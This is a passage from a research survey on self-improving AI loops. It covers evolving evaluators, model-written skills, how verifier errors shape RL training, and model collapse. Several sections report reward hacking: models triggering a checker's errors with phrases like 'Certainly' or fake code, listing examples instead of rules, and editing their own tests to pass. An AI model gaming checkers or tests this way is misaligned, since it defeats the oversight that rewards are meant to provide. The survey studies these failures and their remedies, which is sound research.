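Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to which agent will produce good descendants. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, note that an agent's own success rate predicts its descendants' results poorly. The Huxley Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin version, therefore chooses which agents to modify by their clade metaproductivity,

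$$\mathrm{CMP}(a)=\frac{S_a^C}{S_a^C+F_a^C},$$

where $S_a^C$ and $F_a^C$ count the successes and failures of agent $a$ and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 24 of 60, while agent B solves 10 of 20 and its descendants solve 38 of 60. A is the better programmer, but its CMP is 45% and B's is 60%, so the search is more likely to build on B.

This comes close to measuring the method separately from the product, although descendants can also score well just because they inherited good tools. Another successor, HyperAgents, also makes the part that carries out the modifications editable and extends the approach beyond programming. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) is among the newest additions to this family.

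### Changing the evaluator as well

All the systems discussed so far kept their evaluator fixed during the search. That is a problem for work such as writing papers, for which no benchmark exists, and it can also limit progress when a benchmark becomes too easy. The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its evaluators alongside its agents. On programming tasks, for example, it supplements the tests by developing a model-based reviewer that judges the programming agent's code.

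The search is divided into epochs. During each epoch, one fixed reviewer scores every agent, while possible replacements are tested on separate examples with known verdicts, such as code changes that people had accepted or rejected. A replacement takes over at the end of the epoch only if it does better than the current reviewer on those examples. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer, since they aren't comparable with the new reviewer's scores. The standard for choosing reviewers therefore normally stays outside the self-improvement loop, even though the reviewer changes.

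To avoid trusting a lucky score, the system ranks candidates by a cautious estimate that Iacob and colleagues call best-belief:

$$\mathrm{BB}_\epsilon(a)=\mathrm{Quantile}_\epsilon\left[\mathrm{Beta}(1+S_a,\,1+F_a)\right].$$

The Beta distribution describes which success rates are plausible after $S_a$ successes and $F_a$ failures. Its 5th percentile is about 53% for an agent with 8 successes in 10 attempts and about 62% for one with 70 in 100. The system ranks the second agent higher because that agent's score is based on ten times as many attempts.

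On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of tasks that the search hadn't used. An agent from a similar search with fixed evaluators solved 75.0%, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra at the same low reasoning setting, solved 68.8% in a simple harness. The percentages for both searches, at every reasoning setting, are consistent with a test of 28 tasks. If the test was that size, the 7-point lead over the fixed evaluators is a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot the lead was smaller, 71.7% against 69.9%, though the search used fewer tokens.

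The evaluator can also stay the same while the tasks get harder. In another experiment, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Adding larger and larger obstacles to its path raised the average score on a separate jumping task from 0.306 to 0.365. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them.

Gains are harder to interpret when other models have to grade the result. With similar resources used for each search, four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by the Red Queen system's writer and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system, but that system's writer still leads without it, at 42.0% against 25.7%. The reviewers' disagreement is a bigger concern. One accepted 2% of the Red Queen writer's papers and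 another accepted 81%, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to the papers' quality.

The Red Queen system's best prover received an average grade of 4.33 out of 7 for its proofs, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the human-designed pipeline was slightly ahead, 4.08 to 4.03. Even with all the graders included, it earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of proofs compared with 48.3%.

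The changing evaluators corrected one known fault, a bias toward machine-written papers. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The Red Queen system collected machine-written papers that its previous reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with the known verdicts 80% of the time. Part of the method clearly improved, because a less biased evaluator guided the later search. But rewarding these rejections is right only if the accepted machine-written papers deserved rejection, which may not be true of all of them.

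In a survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later changes. They find no evidence yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Can a model write instructions for itself?

An agent can also store what it has learned in a skill, a folder of written instructions that may include scripts and examples. Skills take much less effort to change than weights. If agents could write good skills, each solved task might make the next one easier.

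*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and software, with programs checking the results. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

On three of those combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills and then solved the task with them. It scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas human-written skills added between 18.2 and 24.8 points on the same combinations. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, human-written skills added 16.2 points and model-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3. The tasks and models changed between the versions, so the larger loss doesn't show that newer models write worse skills.

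Li and colleagues examined the agents' records and found that some agents never discovered the skills they had written, and that writing skills took effort away from solving the task. Some skills contained wrong advice, stated confidently. The agents also wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no results to show which advice worked.

Evaluation-guided rewriting revises a skill based on evidence of how well it works. Chen, Wang and Qu give SkillAxe as an example. SkillRevise similarly starts from an imperfect skill and revises it using a record of what the agent did. Both methods improve the skill document but not the agent's ability to write the next one. SkillMaster trains the agent to create, revise and choose skills, which would also improve how the agent writes and revises skills if the ability carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

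## How do loops with an outside checker fail?

An outside checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance rewards a wrong answer, as when the three bakery tests passed a function that works only for trays of 8 rolls. A false rejection withholds the reward from a right answer, perhaps because the answer key lists 1/2 and the model wrote 0.5. In an October 2026 preprint, Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to cause the errors.

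### How much signal is left

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, wrong answers earn $\rho^+$ on average and right answers earn $1-\rho^-$. The difference is the learning signal:

$$J=(1-\rho^-)-\rho^+=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, right answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1, so the difference, $J$, is 0.6. $J$ is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

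After the usual scaling by the group's average and standard deviation $\sigma$, only this difference counts, and the average scores of right and wrong answers end up $J/\sigma$ apart. If half the answers are right, this gap is 1.22 for the checker in the example and 2 for a perfect one. Rad and colleagues use it to work out how the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

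where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The direction of change depends only on the sign of $J$. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and a noisier checker only makes this take longer. If it is negative, right answers die out instead. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the verdicts on Python problems, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B did switch from rising to falling as $J$ passed zero.

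One checker can be better than another with the same $J$. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0% at $J=0.3$ when false rejections predominated and 14.6% when false acceptances did, compared with 20.8% without errors. The standard deviation, $\sigma$, may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of error. Suppose 20% of answers are right. A checker that rejects 70% of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones gives almost every answer 0, so $\sigma$ is small and the gap is 1.26. A checker that accepts every right answer and 70% of the wrong ones has a larger $\sigma$ and a gap of 0.70.

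### Random errors

Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Averaged over all the questions, $J$ was 0.2. When half the questions were reversed, $J$ was zero and the model didn't learn.

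Llama-3.1-8B was far less tolerant and collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the questions, although $J$ was then 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. The formula also failed to predict a result in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). Reversing whole groups of answers up to 15% of the time lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing just 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though $J$ was higher in the second case.

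Qwen's tolerance of random errors may partly reflect what it had already learned. Random rewards have a $J$ of zero, but in Shao and colleagues' experiments they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use Qwen, so the evidence that random errors do little harm comes largely from one model family.

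### Errors that a model can trigger

A model can learn to trigger a checker's errors if they depend on what it writes, but not if they are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors that depended on the model's output in an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which both got about 20% of the sums right at the start. In the table, a delay means the model reached about the same accuracy as with the perfect checker, but later.

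| Planted error | What the models learned to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Use another format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Answer in Chinese (Qwen) or confuse the language detector (OLMo) | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Get close | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Open with that word and do the sum as before | Plateau |
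| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Write something like code, with an invented result | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi give the final scores as 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

The formula for $J$ doesn't predict this collapse. The faulty checker accepted every right answer, so $J$ could fall to zero but not below it. But the formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Here, pretend code earned the reward every time, while an honest attempt at the sum earned it only about a fifth of the time at first. Training therefore favoured pretend code over arithmetic, which would have improved with practice. The word "Certainly" did less harm because a model can write it and still do the sum. But once every answer contained it, all answers earned the same reward and the model stopped learning.

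To predict which phrases are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues calculate a phrase's conditional advantage,

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain phrase $t$ and $A^*(y)$ is the score that answer $y$ would get after normalisation if the checker were perfect. A negative value means that answers with the phrase are worse than average. When they repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases, common phrases with negative values led to collapse and common phrases with positive values usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with negative values tended to disappear before they could do any damage. The calculation requires correct verdicts, so it is of little use to somebody who has only the faulty checker.

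A checker with a lower error rate can also do more harm. In another version, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. The models, especially OLMo, ended up worse than with the wider range. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

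### How different checkers err

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. Cai and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, tested one on MATH-500 that rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. Its $J$, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was about 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50.

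The share of right answers that a checker accepts depends on the subject and the checker's settings. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers accepted 86 to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% in general science. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Xin rewrote correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. One configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewritten answers and another accepted 95.2%.

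An answer key rarely accepts a wrong final answer, but it can reward bad reasoning that reaches the right one, as in STaR. According to *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), 20 to 40% of solutions with the right answer often contain an arithmetic error or an inconsistency. A model trained on these flawed solutions learns the bad arithmetic, and later rounds build on it.

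Tests, by contrast, tend to accept wrong answers. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for wrong repairs that would still pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine. Gupta and Joshi report that the search found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests written by a language model can also reject correct answers, and in the same study 61.9% of model-written tests for repairs rejected the correct repair.

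Model judges also usually accept too much, and some of their mistakes are easy to trigger. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Llama-3-70B approved responses consisting of a symbol or a stock phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o approved them 14.6% of the time. Both models are old, but larger judges in the study were not reliably harder to fool. Dash and colleagues found that a judge that shares its weights with the model it scores can also grow more lenient during training.

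The pattern has exceptions. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, measured a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Even a proof checker can certify a proof of a mistranslated statement. Whether a checker errs by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones therefore depends on what it compares and who built it.

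### Why an audit before training isn't enough

Nearly all these rates come from fixed collections of answers, but training changes the answers a model gives. Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 answers. It accepts the 200 that are right and rejects 792 that are wrong, but it also accepts 8 wrong answers because they contain something that fools it. Its false-acceptance rate is 1% (8 of 800 wrong answers). If the model trains on the accepted answers and copies them exactly, 96% of the next batch is right, but the checker accepts all the wrong answers that remain, so its false-acceptance rate rises to 100%. The same effect weakened repeated self-checking.

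The remaining 4% does little harm on these questions. On a harder set, perhaps only 1% of the answers would be right while the trick still appeared in 4%. The trick would then account for four fifths of the answers that the checker accepts, and training would mostly teach it.

Egashira and colleagues observed this growth directly. When they planted the error that accepts near misses, the false-acceptance rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has yet directly measured such growth during reinforcement learning for the natural errors of ordinary checkers, although several training runs have ended as one would expect if it happens.

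Loops with an outside checker can fail through reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the checker was meant to measure. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a yes-or-no judge. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the models settled on within about 170 steps. Models can also game a rule-based program. Helff and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used logic puzzles that ask for a general rule, but their checker tested only whether predictions for the given examples were right. Models learned to list the examples instead of finding a rule, and from about step 250 their reward rose increasingly far above their real performance.

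A model that can edit its own tests has a more direct way to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues let models edit their tests, and two of eight learned to cheat this way through reinforcement learning alone. The real performance of those two levelled off. The team also trained six models on example solutions before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of the examples contained such cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

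But models don't exploit every weakness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used Python problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20, and the wrong acceptances didn't increase over 800 steps. The leak did almost no damage, probably because the model found no general way to write wrong programs that passed, though a leak of this size would look alarming in an audit.

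### Can training fail when the verdicts are right?

All the failures above come from wrong verdicts or from models learning to exploit the checker. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, describes a failure that seems to involve neither. Qwen2.5-7B practised competitive programming problems and received a reward of 1 if a grading program accepted its code and 0 otherwise. In one run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Chen, Wang and Qu cite this coding model, mentioned earlier, in their July 2026 survey as evidence that the training process alone can ruin a loop, even if the reward is sound.

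The grader may have made some mistakes, but they wouldn't explain the fall, because a model that exploits false acceptances keeps earning rewards and this model lost them. Lin attributes the fall to training that first strengthens useful habits and then narrows the model to a few brittle patterns. Rad and colleagues' equation rules out a fall in accuracy when $J$ is 1, but it describes the average effect of very small steps. Real training takes larger steps based on a limited number of samples.

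Lin also trained the model in series of ten successive runs of 20 steps each, with five random seeds. On average, pass@1 peaked at 34.3% within a run and ended at 16.6%. In a separate set of 50-step runs, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent the fall. GRPO, which uses the group normalisation from the bakery example, left almost the same gap between peak and end, but raised the score at the end of a series from 11.8% to 20.7%. Stopping each run soon after the expected peak and continuing from the best version raised that score to 22.2%.

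The single dramatic run makes these averages look like stronger evidence than they are. The peak is the highest of 20 noisy scores, so it would exceed the last score even if the model weren't changing. Random variation with a standard deviation of 9 points would produce an average gap of about 17 points. Lin also restarted training from the versions saved at steps 50 and 150 of the long run. Twenty steps later, the restarted models scored 81% and 0%, but their averages over those steps were 27% and 24%, which suggests that individual scores fluctuate widely. The untrained model scored 25%, so neither GRPO nor early stopping improved on it.

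Lin claims the pattern only for this set-up. *Prosperity before Collapse* (2026), which Lin cites, traces a similar rise and fall to the model's output becoming less varied when it trains on out-of-date samples. The size of the effect remains uncertain. A correct reward identifies the better answers, but it clearly doesn't guarantee stable training, which also depends on how large each update is and when training stops.

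### Remedies and what they were tested against

If the errors are random and their rates are known, a simple calculation can correct the reward. Replace each reward $r$ with

$$\frac{r-\rho^+}{J}.$$

For the checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, the corrected reward is 1.5 for an accepted answer and −0.17 for a rejected one. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But if $J$ were 0.1, the correction would also multiply random fluctuations in the reward by ten.

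Cai and colleagues use a simpler correction that needs only the false-rejection rate, which they estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small model for a second opinion. In the results that Gupta and Joshi cite, it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a planted error made the checker reject certain formats. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that this correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates. No study in the review tested it against false acceptances that a model could trigger.

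A second check is often the simplest remedy for false rejections. TinyV, a method from 2025, runs a small model only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. However, the small model may introduce false acceptances, and TinyV's developers didn't report how many.

Triggerable errors are harder to remove, because closing one loophole leaves others. Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judges to reject the phrases that had fooled them. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances in their experiments, but a fresh search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Helff and colleagues had more success with their logic puzzles by also testing each proposed rule on a disguised version of the same puzzle, where a rule that only lists the original examples fails. That kept the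 reward close to real performance, but it works only for tasks that can be disguised this way.

Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with the perfect one. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to make improvement come late instead of levelling off. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

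Another approach is to look for signs of cheating inside the model. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, identified a pattern of internal activity associated with shortcuts and reduced the reward for answers that showed it strongly. In a setting where Phi-4-mini could overwrite its evaluator, the share of answers that involved cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and real pass@1 rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

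Checking the reasoning as well as the answer helps filter out lucky guesses. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* recommends this for arithmetic, where a program can recompute the steps. In early rounds, when the model produces few correct solutions, the extra check can leave too few to train on.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against triggerable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. They recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own answers at the beginning and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the reward. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) gives a practical reason for such measurements in its case study of a platform where a model judge decided whether training data was diverse enough to use and failed without any visible sign.

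## What does outside checking add, and how much is needed?

Even with a perfect checker, RLVR trains a model on answers the model wrote itself. It may therefore only make the model more likely to give answers it could already find. If self-assessment does the same, the two methods would differ less than their results suggest.

### Does RLVR only sharpen too?

The main evidence for this objection comes from pass@k results. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find and somewhat reduces the variety of its solutions.

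Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 5%. After training, it solves the first every time and the second never. Mean pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 50%. But with 64 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 96% chance of solving the second, so its mean pass@64 is about 98%. The trained model stays at 50% regardless of the number of attempts, and the base model is already slightly ahead with three.

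This can happen even when every verdict is correct. When a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight samples contain no correct answer, and those groups produce no update. Training on the other problem still changes the same weights, and it may teach the model habits that don't suit this one.

Training on majority votes can cause similar losses without lowering pass@1. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) in which three models trained this way became unable to solve 21.6% of the problems and newly able to solve only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

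Even if RLVR never teaches a model a new answer, it can still favour different answers than self-assessment would. In the bakery problem, the model could already produce both 72 and 93, but only the answer key trained it towards 72. An outside checker can overturn the model's existing preferences, whereas sharpening in the strict sense follows them.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows how much room there is for outside checking to help. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. Before training, a single random sample was correct 23.5% of the time, and 64 samples per problem included a correct answer to all 29. These were school problems that the model could nearly solve, so the test was unlikely to uncover new abilities. Having a correct answer among 64 samples is also of little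 use without a way to identify it.

Pass@k also becomes less informative as k grows, because some correct answers are guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. A base model that catches up after a thousand attempts may therefore have guessed some answers rather than reached them through sound reasoning.

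The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for much longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), its developers argue that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model failed to solve even with heavy sampling. In the GSM8K experiments, sustained training also improved reasoning modestly, in addition to a much larger gain from learning the format.

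*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved but includes an argument that would settle it in the sceptics' favour. According to this argument, reinforcement learning can't extend what a model is able to reason about because it never introduces word choices outside the base model's distribution. Taken literally, this doesn't settle the dispute, because a language model gives every token some probability and so every possible proof is already in its distribution. The dispute depends instead on whether the model would produce the proof in a practical number of attempts.

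Suppose a solution requires ten correct choices in a row and the base model makes each with probability 10%. It would find the whole solution once in 10 billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each probability to 90%, the model finds it 35% of the time. The base model could already make each correct choice, but for practical purposes training has given it a new ability.

The shorter problems are essential because training needs some successes to start from. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting, a model learned a new action once it had seen enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded. The required number of groups could be calculated before training, and the calculation held for several model sizes and training rules. This fits AlphaProof, which progressed to harder statements and reached a level that its earlier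 versions couldn't match even with far more search. AlphaProof's result is also clearer evidence than a rising AIME score, because a model can't produce a Lean proof by guessing a number.

Short training runs on a fixed set of problems probably do little more than make a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. Long runs with a supply of problems at the right difficulty seem able to do more, but this is still disputed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* attributes the gain to a few decisions that the base model would not make, but it tested only one trained model.

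### A simulation with true and invented evidence

The effect of outside evidence is hard to isolate in language models because they start with so much knowledge. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, used a much simpler learner. It had to identify which of 11,250 possible rules, such as a repeating pattern, generated a sequence of zeros and ones.

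The learner began with eight bits of the sequence and received one more in each of 14 cycles. In the closed loop, the new bit came from the rule the learner currently favoured. In the second version, it was the true bit, taken from the hidden rule at a random position. In the third, the learner selected the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most and received the true bit there. The team repeated this for 48 hidden rules and tested how well the learner predicted 64 other bits.

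| Source of new bits | Accuracy on other bits | Hidden rule found | Average cycles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% | 14.7 |
| True bits at random positions | 99.0% | 87.5% | 7.3 |
| True bits at the most disputed positions | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

If a loop never found the rule, the averages count that as 15 cycles. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the closed loop learned almost nothing. Yet its chosen rule agreed with all the evidence it had accepted, as in the other two loops, so agreement with self-generated evidence did not indicate progress.

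The result was almost inevitable, because the closed loop accepted only bits that its current rule had predicted, so nothing it accepted could change the rule. A language model can sometimes do better, because judging an answer may use knowledge that writing it did not, as when Gemini critiqued its own Blocksworld plans. The simulation therefore understates what self-assessment can achieve in a model with unused knowledge.

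It also makes outside verification look easier than it usually is. The "verifier" gave the learner parts of the correct answer, without errors and exactly where the learner asked for them, rather than accepting or rejecting its proposals. That resembles getting labels on request more than running a test suite. The hidden rule was also always among the 11,250 candidates, whereas a language model may be unable to represent or find the right solution.

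Another experiment with the same collection of rules shows that computation can replace some of the evidence. Zenil and colleagues kept the evidence at 16 bits and let the learner consider longer and longer rules. Averaging the predictions of all the rules that fitted gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same bits. But many rules fitted those 16 bits, and more computation couldn't determine which was the hidden one.

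### Checking only part of the training

A language model's training can combine self-assessment with outside verification. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) selects the model's answer by majority vote and uses Lean to decide whether to reward it. A separate pipeline translates the majority answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the samples with that answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. One proof attempt covers the whole group of samples, which takes much less computation than checking every different answer.

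A failed attempt is harder to interpret. The answer may be wrong, or the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the weakness of voting, while giving every sample 0 would stop learning on that problem. The method instead penalises the majority and compares the minority answers with one another:

$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\alpha+c\alpha^2 & \text{if sample } i \text{ gave the majority answer},\\ \alpha\,(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

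Here $\alpha$ is the majority's share, $c$ sets the size of the penalty, $z_i$ is the share of the other minority samples that agree with sample $i$, and $\bar z$ is the average of those shares.

In the bakery problem, a faithful translation would make it impossible to prove that 93 rolls are left. The majority answer, 93, has a share of 0.625, and the three minority samples all answer 72. The reward is −0.23c for each sample that answers 93 and +0.39c for each that answers 72. After the usual scaling, these become −0.77 and +1.29, the same values as scoring against the answer key would give.

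The same calculation does harm if the votes are reversed and the translation fails, because with five votes for 72 and no proof, the model would learn to prefer 93. The fallback therefore works only if unproved majorities are usually wrong. On harder problems, the most popular minority answer may also be wrong.

The results were nonetheless close to those with true labels. Gupta and Joshi cite an average of 35.40 over nine tests with the Lean check and 35.56 with true labels, and they report a similar match for all three models tested. Chen and colleagues also report higher pass@k than with true labels, possibly because the fallback preserves minority answers. These results are impressive given that about 15% of accepted answers were wrong. But while the method reduces the need for human labels, it doesn't reduce the checking, since it still attempts a proof for every problem at every step.

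#### Buying a few labels

Labeling only some of the problems can be enough if they are chosen well. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes and saw the usual rise and fall in performance. When they removed the problems on which the majority was wrong, training stayed stable. Identifying those problems required an answer key, but the result is good evidence that wrong votes caused the collapse.

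They then measured how much a true label would change the training update for each problem. If $A$ is the list of scaled rewards that the samples would get from the true label and $\tilde A$ the list they get from the vote, the corrective advantage gap is

$$s=\left\|A-\tilde A\right\|_2.$$

The gap is zero when the model's most common answer is right, because the label would change nothing. For the bakery problem it is 5.66, because the label reverses every reward. On a harder problem, where two of the eight samples share a wrong answer, the others are scattered and none is correct, the gap is 2.83. The true label would cancel a harmful update there, but there would be no correct sample to reward. A label is therefore most valuable when the model's most common answer is wrong but some of its samples are right.

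Gupta and Joshi report that labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the problems were chosen using this measure, but not when they were chosen at random. Much of the difference comes from how many errors the labels correct. Suppose the majority is wrong on 40 of 100 problems. Labeling 20 problems at random would correct about eight errors and leave 32, while labeling 20 problems that the majority got wrong would correct 20 and leave 20.

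Calculating the gap requires the true label, so nobody could use it to choose which problems to label. The practical version, CARE, predicts the gap with small classifiers that use the model's internal activity, the lengths of its answers and the pattern of agreement. CARE keeps the votes predicted to be reliable, requests labels for the unreliable cases where they seem most valuable, and discards the rest. With labels for 20% of the problems, it did better than plain majority voting across several models and came much closer to the results of training with all the labels.

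This doesn't prove that the other 80% of the problems contributed much. In one test, the team trained only on the problems with the most useful labels, without any votes, and still saw strong gains. Any mixture of labels and votes therefore has to beat a model trained by ordinary RLVR on a well-chosen fifth of the problems. Also, the stated goal is to maximise the accuracy of the best checkpoint. Identifying that checkpoint requires labelled test problems, and accuracy could decline after it.

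#### Giving checked answers more votes

Even a poor checker can be useful if its judgment isn't final. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a verifier model writes a Python program for a problem, an interpreter runs it, and the verifier compares the result with the model's answer. A matching answer gets several votes, and every other answer gets one. The interpreter does the arithmetic reliably, but the program may be solving the wrong problem.

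Gupta and Joshi report that only 25 to 39% of the answers this check confirmed were correct, yet the weighted votes beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and test. This can happen when correct answers are rare and the check's mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. Suppose 10 of 100 samples are right, 20 share one wrong answer and the rest are scattered across other wrong answers. The check confirms 24 samples, of which eight are right and four have the popular wrong answer, so its precision is 33%. If each confirmed sample counts five times, the right answer gets 42 votes and the popular wrong one gets 36.

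Discarding all unconfirmed answers made results worse, probably because it gave the tool too much influence on problems the model already solves. If 60 of 100 samples are right but the tool confirms only two wrong ones, the filter chooses a wrong label. If each confirmed sample instead counted as five votes, the two wrong samples would have 10 votes against 60 for the right answer.

### Training on model output over generations

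Loops can also fail slowly, over many generations of models. When each new model trains on text from the previous one, rare content gradually disappears. This is called model collapse, and Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in 2024. Unlike training collapse, it can happen without any reward signal, and accuracy on common questions may not drop for a while.

Zenil and colleagues separate two parts of the problem. Suppose a model with distribution $Q$ produces unlimited text and a successor with distribution $R$ learns to predict it. The average loss is

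$$H(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R),$$

which is lowest when $R=Q$. A perfect copy is therefore the best possible result, so the training gives no direction for improvement.

The decline happens because real samples are finite. If 1% of a model's recipes are for rye bread and it writes 100 recipes, there is a 37% chance that none of them is for rye bread. A successor that copied such a sample exactly would never write a rye bread recipe. Let $q_i$ be the probability of each kind of output and $N$ the number of samples. A common measure of variety, $V=1-\sum_i q_i^2$, is then multiplied on average by $1-1/N$ in each generation. This result assumes that each generation copies frequencies exactly. Neural networks also generalise, so the result shows how variety can disappear but not how quickly.

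Real data counteracts the loss. In the simplest model, each generation is a mixture of a fixed real distribution $P$ and the previous model:

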